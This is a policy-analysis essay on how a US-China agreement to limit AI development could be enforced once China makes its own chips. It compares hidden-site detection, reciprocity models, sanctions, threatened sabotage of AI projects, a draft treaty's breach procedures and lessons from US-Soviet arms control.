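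The draft would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, although such research is hard to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to watch many of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site must be before each part of enforcement fails. They conclude that, as sites shrink, finding hidden chips would fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

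| H100-equivalents at the site | Power use | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that missed every data centre below 10 megawatts in its test sample. Electricity records help little with the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. A government could also hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 29 days.

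Inspectors have an easier job with chips they already know about, because they can watch each one or cut the power to a whole building from a single point. For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the parties can halt production at any plant they can't track. But once China makes its own chips, those plants would be SMIC's, and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter.

### Complying because the other side would resume

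Under reciprocity, each country keeps to the limits because its rival would otherwise resume development. This works without control over the rival's supplies. Game theorists model it as a choice that both countries make in every round. Let $T$ be a country's payoff in a round when it breaks the limits and its rival complies, $R$ its payoff when both comply, and $P$ its payoff when both race. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a country gives the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the agreement will last.

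If one breach ends the agreement for good, a country complies when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate the case for racing with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 when both countries hold back and 2 when both race. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but we can use the values as an example. The threshold discount factor is $(4-3)/(4-2)$, or one half. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 22. At 0.4, complying is worth 5 and cheating about 5.3, so the agreement collapses.

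A round lasts as long as it takes the rival to discover a breach and respond. If a government values next year's payoffs 20% less than this year's, its discount factor is 0.89 for a six-month round but only 0.41 for a four-year round. Inspections therefore support reciprocity by shortening the time a cheater benefits from cheating. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that repeated contracts in general have such a threshold if both sides learn of violations at the end of each round.

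A threat to resume AI development is easier to believe than a threat to cut off chips, because the country that carries it out usually benefits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model's main example, a government that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so it restarts, even though this ends the pause and makes a catastrophe more likely.

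The rival also has to restart in time. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that cheated two years later would need less than six months. Inspectors would therefore have to find later cheating sooner, which would cost more. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than either government gained from the pause. If computing power doubled every three months, this would happen after about 11 months.

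A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the governments need at least 6.9 months. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, but they suggest that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would weaken reciprocity as well as the threat of a cutoff. They also give the governments a reason to cap their stocks of chips even if neither depends on the other for supply.

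In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider agreements that leave chips in place under monitoring. They think a country could abandon such an agreement suddenly but might gain little by being first, presumably because its rival could restart just as quickly.

### When one breach could settle the contest

Reciprocity fails if a breach leaves the rival unable to respond. Suppose a breach has a probability $q$ of giving the cheater a lead that its rival can never undo, so that the cheater receives $T$ in every later round. The condition for complying becomes

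$$\delta(1-q) \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, a country complies only if $q$, the chance that cheating gives it a decisive lead, is below about 44%. If $q$ is above 50%, the country cheats no matter how much it values future payoffs. If a decisive lead were worth 10 a round instead of 4, a chance of about 11% would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

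Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because a country hit by a first strike can still retaliate, for instance from submarines. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at nearly all intellectual work, would have no such second strike. The winner would dominate the loser in every field, so the loser's threat to retaliate would not deter it.

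People disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. But the paper warns that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

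Governments could make reciprocity work better by reducing the damage a rival could do with a temporary lead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, based on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Both approaches would lower $q$, though hardening power grids and military networks takes years.

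The payoffs also depend on how dangerous governments think AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophes that would also hurt the winner. If racing alone carried more than a 25% chance of leaving a country with nothing, its expected payoff would fall from 4 to below 3, and the country would do better to comply even without a threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar model to look for the costs at which states would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. This argument would not persuade a government that believes its own scientists can control superintelligence.

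### Sanctions, shared benefits and inspections

The table compares the penalties that would remain if a chip cutoff no longer worked.

| Response to a breach | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the country imposing it | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Months | Loses the safety the limits provided | Too late if the breach is decisive |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Days for banks, months for factories | High, especially if China withholds minerals | Pressure at home to lift them |
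| Exclusion from shared AI benefits | At once for online services | Low | China has good models of its own |
| Sabotage or attack | Hours to weeks | Could start a war | May only delay the project |

Wider sanctions could do far more economic damage than a chip cutoff, and China couldn't escape them by building better chips. But their cost makes them harder to threaten, and they have seldom made a rival give up something it considered vital. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations. Beijing could answer that Washington left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

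An international body that ran a model for its members could quickly and easily exclude a violator from the shared benefits by switching off its access. But this would put little pressure on China unless the shared model were much better than Chinese ones, and a model that good might be too dangerous to share.

Inspections make penalties faster and easier to justify. Inspectors at a Chinese chip plant could compare the silicon going in with the chips coming out, and follow the chips to registered data centres. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh and scan vehicles but couldn't enter the factories. A similar arrangement would protect SMIC's manufacturing secrets. Inspectors would need to see more of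 a data centre, though, because heat and power use reveal little about what its chips are computing.

### Threatening the projects themselves

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a country close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to cyberattacks on data centres and then to missile strikes. The threat would work just as well against a project that used Chinese chips as against one that used American chips.

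Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that no state could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, so governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. Frontier data centres are easy targets because they are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on steps of escalation and discuss which activities would provoke an attack. Their main example is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help.

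MIRI, whose staff wrote the Scher draft, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that foreign governments couldn't monitor this red line. Automation of research increases gradually, so a country could keep advancing without ever clearly crossing the line, and the last stage might happen too fast for a response. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly objects that rivals can see little of each other's progress.

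Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. The power grid is a weak comparison, though, because anyone attacking a grid knows they are doing so, while a government funding ordinary AI research may not know that its rival sees the work as a bid for dominance.

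The critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, add that a country loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a forbidden project would cost 10 to attempt and be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage would stop it 80% of the time, attempting it would still bring an average net gain of 10. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter it.

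An attacker could put more pressure on the rival by threatening targets outside the project, but that would bring the countries closer to war. A missile strike on Huawei's campus at Horinger would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a project, because it shows that the attacker is willing to go further. They also think the danger would push governments to accept inspections as a safer alternative. MIRI finds this circular, since governments would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

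Fear of sabotage might also lead a country to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a leading state could avoid a preventive attack by signalling that it wouldn't use a decisive lead to override another state's sovereignty. The signal would have to be hard to fake, because a state that planned to dominate others would want to send it too.

### What a draft agreement prescribes after a breach

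The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues combines several of these responses. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that failed, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore reach the site in about a week, whereas a dispute over access to such a site under the Iran nuclear agreement could last up to 24 days.

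If the council found a violation, it could:

- require more monitoring or restrict the country's AI activities
- require it to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to destroying data centres

A country with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could also take Protective Actions on its own. It would normally have to try sanctions or other peaceful measures first, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review the action, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate if it was measured.

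The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and a special inspection would need consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. In a serious dispute, enforcement would quickly depend on whether one of them was willing to attack the other. A government that had just broken the treaty would also have little reason to honour its promise not to retaliate. MIRI criticises MAIM for much the same dangers, but the draft sets its limits far earlier, at training runs and groups of chips that inspectors can check. That gives governments more time to settle a dispute before considering force.

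A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger barriers, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently disable each other's chips. Switches fitted while China still wanted foreign chips could remain useful after it stopped importing them, provided Chinese-made chips had switches too.

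### What held up US-Soviet arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons even though neither supplied the other with them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, the INF Treaty banned a class of shorter-range missiles, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut long-range forces. Both governments could check compliance with most of these limits using satellites, which the ABM Treaty forbade them to obstruct, and the later treaties added inspections.

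A small breach of START would have gained either side very little. The treaty allowed each country 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so hiding 60 more would have added only 1%, and the other side could still have retaliated from its submarines. Missiles also took years to build and deploy. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment that judged START's verification partly by whether the United States could respond in time to significant cheating. That standard was easier to meet for nuclear weapons than it would be for AI, because one hidden training run might matter far more than 60 hidden warheads and take only weeks.

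The ABM Treaty supported reciprocity by keeping the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares this to regimes based on the threat of sabotage, which also depend on each side staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

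The prospect of further agreements also encouraged compliance. The United States said it would not conclude the START treaty until the Soviet Union dismantled its illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the Soviet government agreed to do so.

The treaties weakened when one side stopped wanting the limits. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, but that treaty had never taken effect, so the penalty was too small to change American policy. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Reciprocity allowed the United States to respond to the alleged breach, but it didn't restore the limit.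 In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

Countries outside an AI agreement could cause the same trouble. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up within a couple of years. Both governments would then have reason to leave the agreement unless they could bring other countries in. Their joint control of chip supply would still help them do that, because most countries will depend on foreign chips long after China has stopped needing them.

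### Buying inspections that outlast the chips

An offer of chips could persuade China to accept inspections that it would later keep for its own reasons. The largest burden comes at the start, when Beijing would have to declare its data centres, move chips into monitored buildings and reveal sensitive information. Suppose China counts these steps as a loss of 30 units and running the inspections as a loss of 10 a year, but values the right to inspect American sites at 12 a year. Without chips, its net gain of 2 a year would take 15 years to make up for the initial loss, so it would probably refuse. Chip deliveries worth 30 in the first few years would offset that loss. China would then still gain 2 a year by continuing the inspections, even after it no longer needed the chips.

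This works only if Chinese inspectors get similar access in the United States. If only China were inspected, it would lose 10 a year once it no longer needed the chips, and would have a strong reason to expel the inspectors. North Korea, which had no American sites to inspect in return, expelled its inspectors within weeks of losing its oil deliveries. China must also still prefer mutual limits to a race, because a government that planned to break out would place little value on the right to inspect American sites.

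Some gains from early inspections would last even if China later expelled the inspectors. A count of China's existing chips would remain useful, though less so each year as new chips replaced them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors found all the existing chips at the start and tracked every new one, they would not have to search for hidden stocks later. Inspectors who watched Chinese chip plants expand would also know roughly how much those plants could produce. And the expulsion would warn the other parties, perhaps months before a large training run was complete.

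Washington should therefore use its early leverage to secure a full count of chips and access to SMIC's plants, rather than the lowest possible ceiling for training runs. Beijing can abandon a ceiling in a day, whereas chips hidden from inspectors at the start become more dangerous every year as training needs fewer of them. The United States would have to open its own chip plants and data centres on the same terms, including those that serve its military and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, but each government would then suspect the other of hiding forbidden work there.
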